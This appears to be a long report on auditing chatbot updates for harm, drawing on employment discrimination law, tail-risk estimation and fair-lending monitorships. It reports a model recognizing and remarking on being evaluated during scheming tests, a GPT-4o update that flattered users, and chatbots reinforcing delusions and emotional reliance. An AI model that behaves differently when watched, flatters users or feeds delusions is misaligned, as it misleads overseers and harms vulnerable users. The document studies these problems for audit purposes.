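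An auditor who asks each question once will usually miss a harmful reply that the model gives one time in a thousand. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate such small probabilities without sampling thousands of replies. They sample from a second model that misbehaves more often, and weight each reply by the audited model's probability of writing it divided by the second model's. If the second model is 1,000 times as likely to write a harmful reply, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The method requires the audited model's probabilities, which an auditor using only the public app can't see.

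### When the model recognizes a test

A model may behave better, or just differently, when it recognizes a test. The measured harm rate would then be wrong even if the sample were large and the labels perfect. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each of six sets of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classified about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replays as tests.

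Recognizing a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's written reasoning included explicit remarks about being evaluated in 27% of runs from one set of tests for scheming, 1.2% of runs from a set about cheating on tasks, and 0.018% of real conversations. These figures exclude any awareness that the model didn't write down, so the true rates may be higher.

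An auditor can make a test more realistic by starting from real conversations and using the same tools and settings as the public product. Measuring the same behavior in production also helps. If the rate there is much higher than in comparable test conversations, the auditor should not rely on the test result until somebody has explained the gap.

### Behavior and injury

A harm rate describes what a model writes, and there is much less evidence so far about whether anyone suffers because of it. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, expected a wave of patients with "AI psychosis" in his clinic after he began reading about it, but the wave never came.

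Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients treated between December 2022 and April 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the researchers classified 28 patients, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to a chatbot. In 64% of those cases the chatbot made existing symptoms worse, and it rarely set off new ones. The search relied on keywords such as "ChatGPT", so it would miss any patient whose clinician didn't record their chatbot use.

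Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, in May 2024. The timing suggests that the model may have contributed, but more than half of the study period also came after the release. Chatbot use was also growing, and clinicians had more reason to ask about it.

In all such data, it is uncertain whether chatbot use causes distress or distress leads people to use the chatbot. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers". Someone already becoming ill may start talking to a chatbot for hours, and the logs will show heavy use followed by a breakdown even if the chatbot did no harm.

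Conversation logs can show more than diagnoses can, but they also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief and, in some cases, had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. They think the true rate is probably higher, since people who come to harm may never return to tell the chatbot. The rate of harm caused by the chatbot could also be lower, because some of these people might have done the same without it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) follows 19 people who reported psychological harm. It shows in detail how a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but it has no comparison group.

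### Designs that can show cause

An auditor can show that an update changed the model's behavior by replaying the same conversations with the old and new versions. Because the users and their problems are the same, they can't explain a difference in the next reply. Showing this change is enough for a prima facie case if the audit's criteria define the harm as a behavior, but the replay can't show what the users would have done next.

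A randomized rollout can test how an update affects people. The developer chooses by lottery who gets the update first, then compares everyone assigned to each version, including those who stop using it. The lottery should make distressed people equally common in both groups at the start. If an injury normally affects 1 in 10,000 users and the update doubles that rate, the test needs about 235,000 users per group by the formula above, which a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily provide. A lottery is hard to justify if the developer already believes that one version is dangerous, but easier to defend when nobody knows which is safer and some users have to wait for the update anyway.

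Most existing randomized trials measure something broader than the effect of a single update. Sharma and colleagues cite two trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to people's well-being. To challenge a particular update, an auditor needs a trial that compares it with the previous version.

Simple before-and-after comparisons are much weaker. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations became more common in Claude's user feedback around June 2025, shortly after two new models came out. But the increase was spread over several months, and the people giving feedback may have changed. In OpenAI's data, the typical misbehavior rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between models.

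A comparison group that did not receive the update strengthens the design. If the harm rate rises from 2 to 4 per 1,000 among users who got the update, and from 2 to 3 per 1,000 among similar users who kept the old version, the best estimate of the update's effect is an increase of 1 per 1,000, not 2. This assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the update.

None of these designs can show injury without information about people's lives outside the chat. Anthropic has proposed interviewing users after Claude gives them guidance. Researchers could also ask volunteers about their symptoms before an update and again several months later, or get permission to check their medical records. Follow-up alone can show whether the distress came before or after the heavy use. Combined with a randomized rollout, it could show whether the update itself made people's symptoms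 worse.

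## Judging the developer's justification

Once an auditor has shown that an update raises the harm rate, the developer has to explain what the update is for and prove that it serves that purpose. Employers have had to do the same since *Griggs*, mostly when defending tests for job applicants. Auditors can learn from those cases what makes a justification believable, and can see that some judges were too easily convinced.

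### Proving that a test predicts performance

The paper mill in *Albemarle* required applicants for skilled jobs to score 100 on the Beta Examination, a test of nonverbal intelligence, and 18 on the Wonderlic test, which supposedly measured verbal ability. The company had taken the 18 from national norms without checking that it suited a paper mill. Four months before trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for plant officials to run without him. Two supervisors judged which workers in each group did better work than their coworkers. The psychologist then calculated whether the workers they preferred had scored higher on the tests.

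The trial court accepted the company's study, but the U.S. Supreme Court found four defects in it. First, in eight of the ten job groups, supervisors' ratings of workers did not correlate significantly with the pair of tests that applicants had to pass. Nobody had analyzed the skills each job required, so the company could not assume that a good result for one job applied to another. Second, the supervisors' standard was so vague that nobody could tell what they were rating. Third, most of the jobs studied were senior, but the tests screened people for entry-level jobs. Fourth, the study covered 105 experienced workers, all but four of them white, whereas the applicants were younger and mostly inexperienced, and many were not white.

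The Court's footnotes are as useful to an auditor. The company said it had validated its earlier tests when it introduced them, but it kept no record, and the Court refused to rely on officials' vague memories. Some white workers already in high-ranking jobs could not pass the tests, which suggests the jobs did not require those scores. The Court also warned that a study closely controlled by one side in a lawsuit "must be examined with great care".

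The 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection set technical standards for such studies. The Justice Department issued an opinion against the guidelines in 2026, but their account of how to validate a test does not depend on their legal force. An employer can validate a test in any one of three ways, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi explained in *Hearn v. City of Jackson* (2003). The right-hand column lists what a developer might do instead.

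| Validation | What an employer shows | What a developer could show |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | People who score higher on the test do the job better | People who have the feature complete more tasks correctly than people who don't |
| Content | The test is a sample of the job, such as typing for a typist | A coding feature works on programming tasks drawn from ordinary use |
| Construct | The test measures a trait that the job requires, such as reasoning ability | The feature raises a score for "empathy", the score really measures empathy, and empathy helps users |

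Construct validation is the most demanding kind of validation because the employer has to prove both that the test measures the trait and that the trait matters. A developer who defends an update by calling the new model "warmer" likewise has to prove that its tests measure warmth and that warmth matters.

### A study that validated itself

Chicago hired paramedics without a physical test until 2000. Over the next nine years, about 800 men and 300 women took its new test, and 98% of the men and 60% of the women passed. The five women who sued the city in *Ernst v. City of Chicago* (7th Cir. 2016) were licensed paramedics who already moved patients safely for other employers.

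The city's consultant had tested the strength and stamina of 52 volunteer paramedics and collected ratings of their work from supervisors and peers. The ratings did not support the test. Women's ratings averaged 90% to 93% of men's, but their leg-lift scores averaged only 66%. The consultant set the ratings aside, partly because only 46 of the volunteers had been rated, and compared the strength scores with performance on three simulated tasks. She had checked the reliability of one of those tasks on only seven people.

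The Seventh Circuit found that the volunteers were fitter than ordinary paramedics and that the simulated tasks did not resemble the job well. In one task, a single person lifted a stretcher 13 times while its weight rose from 90 to 220 pounds. Real paramedics usually share the weight or use wheels, and they typically carry a patient less than 100 feet. Most importantly, nobody had validated the simulated tasks. The city had shown only that the results of two of its own tests agreed, which the court called "a statistical form of self-affirmation". The court ordered judgment for the women without reaching the third step.

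One of the court's criticisms is weaker than it sounds. When the volunteers repeated a simulated task that involved carrying equipment upstairs, the reliability coefficient was 0.503, and the court compared this to a coin toss. Jhaveri-Weeks and Bellows (2018), in *Disparate-impact claims in employment and housing*, give much the same reading. But in standard test theory the coefficient is a ratio:

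reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

A value of 0.503 means that about half the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between people and the rest was noise. Random noise usually weakens a correlation, and here even a perfectly measured skill could correlate with the task at no more than √0.503, or about 0.71. The unreliable task was therefore more likely to hide a real connection than to create a false one, so the circular reasoning was the more serious fault.

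A developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it trains a chatbot to score well with an AI grader, and a second grader, built from the same user ratings, scores the new version as more helpful. The two graders agree, but nobody has checked whether users received correct answers.

Courts can still uphold physical tests. Rhodes (2024) reports in *Firefighter Physical Test Not Unlawful Gender Discrimination* that the same court ruled for the city of Madison, Wisconsin, when a rejected firefighter could not show that another test would meet the city's needs.

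### How much need is enough

Even a sound study does not settle how necessary the practice has to be. In the Third Circuit's *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), Philadelphia's transit authority, SEPTA, required police applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In the two years at issue, 55.6% of men and 6.7% of women passed. After women sued, SEPTA hired statisticians, who found that fitter officers made more arrests. One of them testified that this could justify any cutoff, because more fitness always meant more arrests.

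The Third Circuit saw this as the flaw in the evidence. An employer who only has to show that more is better can set the cutoff high enough to exclude almost every woman. The court held that a cutoff with a discriminatory effect must measure the "minimum qualifications necessary" to do the job successfully. SEPTA also had to explain why it had promoted and commended officers who failed its fitness test. It had hired one woman by mistake after she failed the run, and she was later nominated for Officer of the Year.

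SEPTA nevertheless won the second appeal, *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002), under the same standard. The Third Circuit majority relied on a study of twelve job standards, which people who passed the run met 70% to 90% of the time and people who failed met 5% to 20% of the time. The majority took "minimum qualifications" to mean "likely to be able to do the job", and rejected the plaintiffs' argument that a test is too strict if some people who fail it could do the work. Judge McKee dissented, calling the effect on public safety "purely conjectural" because serving officers had regularly failed the test without demonstrable harm. FindLaw's *What defines business necessity in the discrimination context* argues that the court misapplied its own standard.

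In other decisions, courts have required much less. In *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the employer refused to hire anyone taking methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction, for any of its roughly 47,000 jobs. The trial judge had found that many methadone patients were as employable as other people and that a strong majority of those treated for at least a year used no illegal drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the plaintiffs' racial statistics were weak and added, almost in passing, that the rule was in any case "job-related". According to the Third Circuit, the Supreme Court explained in a footnote that the rule significantly served the goals of safety and efficiency. The Supreme Court later used similar language in *Wards Cove*, requiring a practice to serve legitimate goals "in a significant way", which ruled out little more than flimsy excuses.

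The Third Circuit held that the *Wards Cove* standard did not survive the 1991 Act, though it acknowledged the argument that *Wards Cove* had merely clarified *Griggs*. The wording of the standard may matter less than judges' willingness to apply it. Selmi surveys the case law in *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* and concludes that courts "readily accept most proffered justifications". He also argues that the validation guidelines suit written tests and little else, so an auditor should use their questions but not expect the guidelines to work as a checklist for software.

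### Where justifications go wrong

Both Albemarle and SEPTA commissioned their main studies because of a lawsuit. Courts do not automatically reject such studies, as SEPTA's eventual victory shows. But a company that already knows which answer it needs can choose the measure, sample and comparison that produce it. Chicago's consultant changed her measure of performance after the first one gave an unfavorable result. A developer who tests a useless feature against twenty measures of benefit may well find that one appears to improve by chance. An auditor who tests twenty groups of users similarly risks a false alarm.

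The measures themselves are often poor. Albemarle's supervisors had no clear idea what "a better job" meant. In SEPTA's case, the Third Circuit at first doubted that arrests measured good policing, because an officer should try to control a situation without arresting anyone. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a prison defended height and weight requirements for guards by saying the job demanded strength. As the Third Circuit recounts, the Supreme Court replied that the prison could test strength directly.

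Judges are most lenient when an employer appeals to safety. Judge Weis, dissenting in *Lanning*, would have placed a lighter burden on employers whenever public safety is at stake. Jhaveri-Weeks and Bellows describe two appeals courts that let organizations bar people with criminal records, in one case from driving disabled passengers and in the other from coaching young athletes. Both courts relied on experts who said that such people were more likely to commit a crime, even if the absolute chance was very small. The leniency is understandable, because wrongly striking down a safety rule may get someone hurt, while wrongly excluding a good applicant attracts little notice.

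A chatbot developer could similarly argue that an update that makes the chatbot agree with distressed people protects them by keeping them talking. That may be true, but the challenger is also worried about people's safety, so appealing to safety can't settle the matter. The auditor should ask how many people the update protects and what happened to similar people who didn't have it. If users of the old version came to no more harm, the developer is in the same position as SEPTA with its decorated officers.

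### What a developer would have to show

No court has applied this step to a chatbot's harm rate, so the audit's own criteria have to set the standard. Under *Lanning*'s strict standard, almost every justification would fail, since no chatbot strictly needs to remember its users. That standard also merges the second step with the third, because an employer loses if a lower cutoff would be enough. The *Wards Cove* standard is loose enough that almost any justification would pass. A reasonable middle course is to make the developer prove a benefit that meets a minimum size set beforehand in the criteria, and to consider in step three whether a safer design could provide it.

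The developer should first name a purpose specific enough that the practice could fail to serve it. "Improving the user experience" is too vague. A developer defending a chatbot's memory of past conversations might instead say that it helps people finish long projects sooner.

The developer then has to show that memory does this, preferably by switching the feature on for a random half of willing users and comparing the results. The defects in the *Albemarle* evidence apply here almost directly. Evidence that memory helps programmers doesn't justify using it in late-night conversations about someone's marriage, and tests on the company's adult staff are weak evidence about teenagers. A developer with evidence only about programmers could keep memory for them but would have to justify it separately for other users.

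The auditor should hold the developer's statistics to the same standard as the challenger's. Suppose users rate 61.0% of 100,000 replies as helpful with a feature on, and 60.5% of another 100,000 with it off. The difference is 2.3 standard deviations, so it is probably real, but its 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. If the criteria require an improvement of at least one point, the developer has not met its burden.

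Some practices are settings that a developer can turn up or down, such as how readily a chatbot agrees with people. If every increase in agreeableness earns slightly better ratings, the developer could use the ratings to justify any amount of it, just as SEPTA could have used its arrest figures to justify any required running time. The developer should have to explain why it chose the setting it did.

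The developer's evidence should date from before the release. Without any record from that time, the auditor can't tell whether the stated purpose was the real one or was invented after the complaint. A short memo with the purpose, the planned test, the result and the name of whoever approved the change would be enough, and a well-run company would probably have one. Later evidence can still count, because some benefits appear only in real use, but the developer should choose the method in advance and let the auditor watch the test or repeat it.

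### Which purposes count

Usefulness is the easiest purpose to accept, provided the developer specifies who benefits and in which tasks. Reducing needless refusals can be an equally good reason. A nurse may need to know which dose of a drug is lethal, and someone who writes about having self-harmed years ago may feel rejected if a chatbot answers only with a helpline number. A developer who loosens a filter for people like these should measure how often the old and new versions refuse harmless requests on the filtered subject, because an overall fall in refusals could come mostly from unrelated questions, such as those about cooking knives.

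User ratings are fair evidence about a reply's tone or layout, where the user is the best judge, but they are poor evidence that its advice was sound, because people can like a reply that is bad for them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained afterwards that its training had made new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. Here the evidence did come before the release, but it measured the wrong thing, as the supervisors' rankings did at Albemarle.

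Engagement, meaning how long people stay and how often they return, should not count as a purpose by itself, because harm can increase it. A man who spends nine hours a night discussing a conspiracy with a chatbot is highly engaged. A developer might reply that a language tutor is useless if nobody comes back to it, but that is a good reason to measure how much of the language people learn, just as the prison should have tested strength directly.

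Saving money is a legitimate business aim, but the people at risk may gain nothing from it. If a cheaper model lets a company offer a free service to people who would otherwise have none, the real purpose is access, and the company can estimate how many people would lose it. If the saving only increases profit, it should not count as a justification for serious harm under the criteria. Cost matters more at the third step, where a safer design may be very expensive.

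Competition is the least convincing reason, because every company in an industry could use it to defend the same bad practice. Albemarle's cutoff of 18 was a national norm, but that did not show the mill needed it. A developer who would lose customers by acting alone has a real problem, but that is a reason to audit its rivals too.

The developer should choose which purpose to claim, since it knows why it built the feature, but it should not decide whether that purpose is acceptable. Whoever writes the audit criteria should list the acceptable purposes beforehand, because an auditor who decides after seeing the results could be influenced by dislike of the company or sympathy for its engineers. In a legally required audit, a legislature or regulator would write the list. In a voluntary one, the developer and auditor would have to agree on it, preferably after consulting some users, because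 users bear the risk and neither side necessarily represents them.

The auditor then judges only whether the evidence is good enough. This partly answers the U.S. Supreme Court's worry, repeated in *Wards Cove*, that judges are generally less competent than employers to restructure a business. An auditor probably couldn't design a better chatbot than the developer, but can still recognize when a test involved the wrong users.

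### What developers already publish

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Some also write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Occasionally a company explains why it released, delayed or withdrew a model. These documents mostly address how dangerous a model is, but the second step of the test is about what the dangerous part is good for. A developer can publish hundreds of pages about a model's dangers without discussing that.

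OpenAI's 2026 study of its GPT-5 models, by Williams and colleagues, is a useful test case because it reports an unfavorable result, a rise in replies that fostered emotional reliance. Judged by *Albemarle*, the study does well in two ways. Its real conversations are much closer to ordinary use than the mill's study was to ordinary applicants, and it measured specific kinds of misbehavior instead of asking whether the model did "a better job". But the company studied its own product, left gaps in coverage, and didn't correct for its AI grader's errors. The study is respectable evidence at step one, but it would fail as a justification because its figures don't show which design choice caused the rise or what users gained in return.

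Outside review can fix one of these weaknesses. The *Albemarle* Court objected that plant officials had run the mill's study "without neutral, on-the-scene oversight". METR provided such oversight when it reviewed Anthropic's report on catastrophic risk and found the conclusion inadequately supported. The risk may be as low as Anthropic thinks, but an inadequately supported conclusion is not enough at this step because the developer bears the burden of persuasion.

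System cards would be far more useful to an auditor if they listed each change that the developer knew had raised a harm rate, along with the benefit the developer expected and the evidence it had at the time. Developers may be reluctant to publish such a list because plaintiffs could use it in lawsuits, but they could give it to the auditor in confidence.

### When nobody can explain the model

A developer may be able to show that an update helps users without knowing how the update works inside the model. Some people would make this step harder for such a developer to pass, because it has chosen to sell something it doesn't understand and would have little reason to learn more if its ignorance had no consequences. In the Danfoss case, the European Court of Justice put the burden of proof on an employer partly because its workers could not understand its pay system. A developer who doesn't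 know why a feature helps also can't be confident that it will keep helping when the users or the subject change. In *Albemarle*, the US Supreme Court refused to let a company extend results to jobs it had not analyzed.

One argument against requiring developers to explain how a practice works is that this step concerns whether the practice serves its purpose, which an experiment can show. The Seventh Circuit gives the example of college entrance exams, which researchers can validate by comparing students' scores with their later grades, without explaining what happens in a student's brain. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Nobody can fully explain any frontier model, so requiring an explanation would fail every developer and would not help an auditor tell careful developers from careless ones.

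The second argument seems stronger, but it should not let the developer claim more than the experiment tested. If the developer can't explain why a feature works, the evidence should count only for the kinds of users, conversations and settings in the experiment. Covering other cases will then take more experiments, which makes this step harder to pass without any special penalty. A developer who understands why the feature works can reasonably extend the result to similar cases.

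The auditor should also distinguish between being unable to explain a model and refusing to explain a decision about it. Engineers may not know which weights make a model flatter people, but somebody decided to train it on thumbs-up ratings, and the auditor can ask that person why.

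## Searching for a less harmful alternative

A developer who proves that a feature helps its users can still lose at the third step if the challenger shows that a safer design would help them about as much. Plaintiffs in discrimination cases have rarely had the data to show this. Researchers have recently found ways to make it easier, at least for programs that approve or reject people. An independent monitor has also carried out a full search for a less harmful alternative at a lending company.

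### What courts have asked for

Under Title VII, the challenger has to show an alternative that the employer "refuses to adopt". The phrase suggests that the employer must have had a chance to adopt the alternative, but the Act doesn't specify when the employer has to learn of it or from whom. In 2016, one appeals court decided two cases about the Boston police and reached different results.

In *Jones v. City of Boston*, the First Circuit returned to the hair tests for cocaine that had led to several Black officers losing their jobs. It held that the tests served a real need, but that a jury could still find for the officers at the third step. The officers' alternative was to keep the hair test and give random urine tests to the few people who failed it. Courthouse News reports that the court thought a jury could find this just as accurate. An expert had described the alternative in a 2003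 affidavit, but the police department kept using the hair test alone. According to the National Law Review, the department was already giving random urine tests to officers who admitted using drugs, so it could not easily argue that they were impractical. The ruling only sent the case back to the trial court, and the city settled in 2023.

In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence*, Black and Hispanic officers challenged the written exam for promotion to sergeant and proposed adding methods such as interviews and simulated police work. They lost, and Black and colleagues cite the case as an example of a court rejecting an alternative because it would cost a lot and might not reduce the disparity. In *Jones*, by contrast, only about eleven people a year had failed the hair test, so following up on them would have cost little.

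Courts and agencies disagree about how good the alternative has to be. Some courts still require it to be "equally effective", a phrase from *Wards Cove*, although Congress rejected that decision's approach in 1991. One trial court read the phrase to mean comparable, not identical. The Department of Housing and Urban Development refused to use the phrase in its 2013 housing rule. Bank regulators have used "approximately equally effective".

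The cost of an alternative matters, but some extra cost is acceptable. In an early case, *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.*, a federal appeals court held that an employer may have to bear some administrative expense to end discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further in its cases against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota, which had let car dealers add their own markup to a borrower's interest rate. Each alternative the Bureau identified would have reduced the lenders' revenue.

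Few cases are decided on whether a less harmful alternative exists. *Albemarle* and the Chicago paramedics' case both ended at the second step because the employers could not justify their tests. Black and colleagues call less discriminatory alternatives "a legal backwater", because plaintiffs were badly placed to find them and defendants had little reason to look.

### The case for making developers search

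Black and colleagues think the law makes the wrong side search for a less harmful alternative. Their argument starts from model multiplicity, which means that many models can be equally accurate at the same task while making their mistakes about different people. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay a loan. Model A approves 20 men who would default and rejects 20 women who would repay. In each group, model B approves ten people who would default and rejects ten who would repay.

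| | Men approved | Women approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Model B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 160 of 200 |

A lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer model B and might never notice it. Black and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory model almost always exists, unless the developer happens to have found the best one already. Developers routinely train and compare many candidate models, so measuring each one's disparity adds little work, but a rejected applicant usually has no access to the data and can't afford experts to search for an alternative.

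They therefore want the developer to prove at the second step, as part of its justification, that it made a reasonable search. They argue that a model is hardly "necessary" if its developer could have found an equally accurate and less discriminatory one with reasonable effort. The plaintiff could still win at the third step by finding an alternative that the developer missed.

The proposed duty to search for alternatives has some legal support. *Lorillard* required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, the 1978 federal guidelines directed employers to look for alternatives when validating a test, and an appeals court took a similar view as late as 2006. But the 1991 Act puts the burden of showing an alternative on the complaining party. The housing department also put it on plaintiffs, partly so that neither side would have to prove a negative. The proposed duty avoids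 most of that problem, because a developer can document a search without proving that nothing better exists.

What counts as a reasonable search would depend on the developer's resources, industry practice and the size of the disparity. Black and colleagues would not let a developer count money it had already spent on the challenged model, and would require it to record why it stopped searching. They accept that even a thorough search of this kind may achieve little when a model is very accurate, because there are few mistakes to redistribute.

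Their evidence comes from models that make one prediction about each person. Nobody has shown that equally useful chatbots differ as much in how often they encourage self-harm. It seems likely that they do, since a chatbot's usefulness to programmers probably depends very little on what it tells someone in crisis, but an auditor would have to test this.

### What a search can find

A company could argue that no equally accurate model is fairer, or that finding one would take impossibly long. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that both arguments are usually weak.

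They score a model by its true positive rate (the share of good applicants it accepts) minus λ times its false positive rate (the share of bad applicants it accepts), where λ sets how costly a bad applicant is. For any model scoring no higher than U*, another model exists that scores at least as well and selects both groups at the same rate:

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of good applicants in each group, with b₁ larger than b₂.

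Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 600 in one group and 500 in the other would repay a loan, and λ is 1. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people and score 1. The way to equalize approvals that lowers the score least is to turn away 100 of the 1,100 people who would repay, which gives a U* of 0.91. A more realistic lender, which approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, scores 0.6. That is below U*, so this lender could in principle equalize approvals without becoming less accurate.

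However, the proof assumes that someone knows in advance who will repay. It shows that a fairer set of decisions exists, but a model that uses only application forms may be unable to reproduce it.

Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large version of the problem in practical time. It is like choosing numbers from a long list so that they add up exactly to a target. Getting close is much easier, and Laufer and colleagues prove that a developer with full information can efficiently get as close as it likes to the lowest possible disparity. If the law requires an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, a developer can't easily use NP-hardness to excuse failing to find one.

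Laufer and colleagues are more concerned that a proposed model may look better on existing data but fail on new applicants. For example, a plaintiff could propose a rule that approves exactly the past applicants who repaid, plus everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and treats the groups equally on the new data, yet no lender could use it. More realistic models, especially complicated ones, can have a milder form of the same fault. Developers normally guard against this by testing on data kept out of training, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to consider how a proposed model is reasonably likely to perform in future.

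It also matters when the evidence became available. Suppose two models look identical before release, the developer picks one arbitrarily, and a year of real applications shows that the other would have been fairer. The developer now has good reason to switch, but the new data are a poor basis for blaming it for the original choice. An audit can report separately whether the developer should change the model now and whether it should have known before release that a fairer one was available.

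Laufer and colleagues also tried a simple search. They retrained a model on random resamplings of its data to get 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups on one set of data, and checked it on another. On a dataset about who earns more than $50,000 a year, this cut the gap by an average of 4.5 percentage points for one type of model and by about 1 point for another, whose performance also improved slightly. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

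Even when the search worked, it often missed the version that turned out fairest on new data. On the income dataset, it selected that version between 30% and 73% of the time, depending on the model and the method. A developer who searched in good faith may therefore have records of a rejected version that looks better in hindsight. Black and colleagues would treat a rejected version as possible evidence that the developer knew of a better option. That seems fair only if the developer's own tests showed at the time that it was better.

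### Arguing from small models

A claimant who can't afford to train a large model might still be able to show that a fairer one exists. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose doing this by training small models and extrapolating from them.

Their method estimates a Pareto frontier, the curve that shows the lowest prediction error a model of a given size can achieve at each level of disparity. If the challenged model lies well above the curve, a model with the same error and less disparity should be possible. They measure error by cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily, and disparity by the gap Δ between the groups' average predicted chances of selection. Leaving out some smaller correction terms, their bound on the frontier is:

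loss(Δ) ≤ B(N, D) − c·c′·log(1 − c″ + Δ) − c·(1 − c′)·log(c″ − Δ)

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of examples in its training data. The constants c, c′ and c″ depend on the population and not on the model. Only B depends on size, and earlier research on large models suggests that it shrinks in a regular way:

B(N, D) = b + k(1/N^α + 1/D^β)

A larger model or more data therefore lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. To estimate the curve for a model the size of the challenged one, the claimant trains several small models on a small sample of the developer's data, adding a penalty for disparity and varying its strength. The claimant plots each model's loss and gap, draws the curve along the lowest points, and fits the formula's seven unknown constants to it. Putting the challenged model's size (N) and data size (D) into the formula then gives the estimate.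 As few as seven small models could be enough, though more would be better. The developer has to disclose only N, D, and some training and test data.

The derivation depends on fairly strong assumptions. A person's group must be independent of their other characteristics and must affect the outcome by shifting a score by a fixed amount. The best model of a given size must also fit every version of the training data about equally well. Cen and colleagues relaxed the independence assumption in their experiments. They generated 10,000 imaginary people with 20 characteristics each, trained models of several sizes with 100 different penalty strengths, and found that one set of constants fitted the results well, though not perfectly. They varied the size of the model but not the amount of data, and they used no real applicants.

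Several different sets of constants also fitted about equally well, which matters a great deal when a claimant extrapolates from small models to a huge one. Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because real frontiers are at least as good as the ones people manage to find. But they suggest that a claimant might choose a fitted curve that lies entirely below the observed points. This makes the challenged model look further from the frontier, which helps the claimant, so a court would want to see the result for every curve that fits. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a court might not accept the estimate as proof, but suggest it could at least support a request for more of the developer's data.

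Lenders also lack data on whether the people they rejected would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for cases like this. Its null hypothesis is that no less-discriminatory alternative exists, so weak data favor the developer, as they do when the law puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff.

None of these methods yet applies to a chatbot's harm rate. A challenger could borrow the idea by retraining small, freely available models to be less flattering and checking whether they become less useful. If models of several sizes stayed just as useful, the developer of a large model would have to explain why it hadn't made the same change, but nobody has established a formula that predicts the result at full scale.

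### A real search at Upstart

The lending platform Upstart uses a model that predicts who will repay a loan from unusual information, including applicants' education. In 2020 two advocacy groups complained that this could disadvantage people from communities of color. Upstart agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, lead an independent review. Under the agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, the firm was to look for less discriminatory practices that "maintain the Model's predictiveness".

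Relman Colfax and its technical partners followed the three legal steps. They found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, and 90% was their threshold for investigating a gap. They assumed that the company could justify predicting repayment. Then they searched for alternatives by removing different combinations of the model's inputs and adjusting its training settings.

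Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of the alternative models the monitor found. Upstart measures accuracy with an error score, where lower is better. The monitor estimated that the existing model's average score was uncertain by about 10 points either way, and was willing to recommend any alternative that scored within that range.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
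|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Monitor's view | Probably acceptable | Not recommended |

Both models would have approved more Black applicants, and model 4 would have brought every group to at least 90% of the comparison rate. Upstart would have gained from either model because it earns fees on accepted loans, but its lending partners would have lost. The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, and the monitor knew they were not.

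Upstart never had to decide on model 2, because it updated its own model before the monitor finished. The monitor asked Upstart to apply the same method to future updates. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations, but not the rule about how much accuracy an alternative may lose.

The two sides measured that loss differently. Upstart tested both models on the same portions of data and looked at the difference on each. Suppose the existing model scores 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 on five portions, where higher is worse, and the alternative scores exactly 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average is 110, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 115 falls within the monitor's range. By Upstart's method, the alternative is clearly worse because it scores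 worse on every portion.

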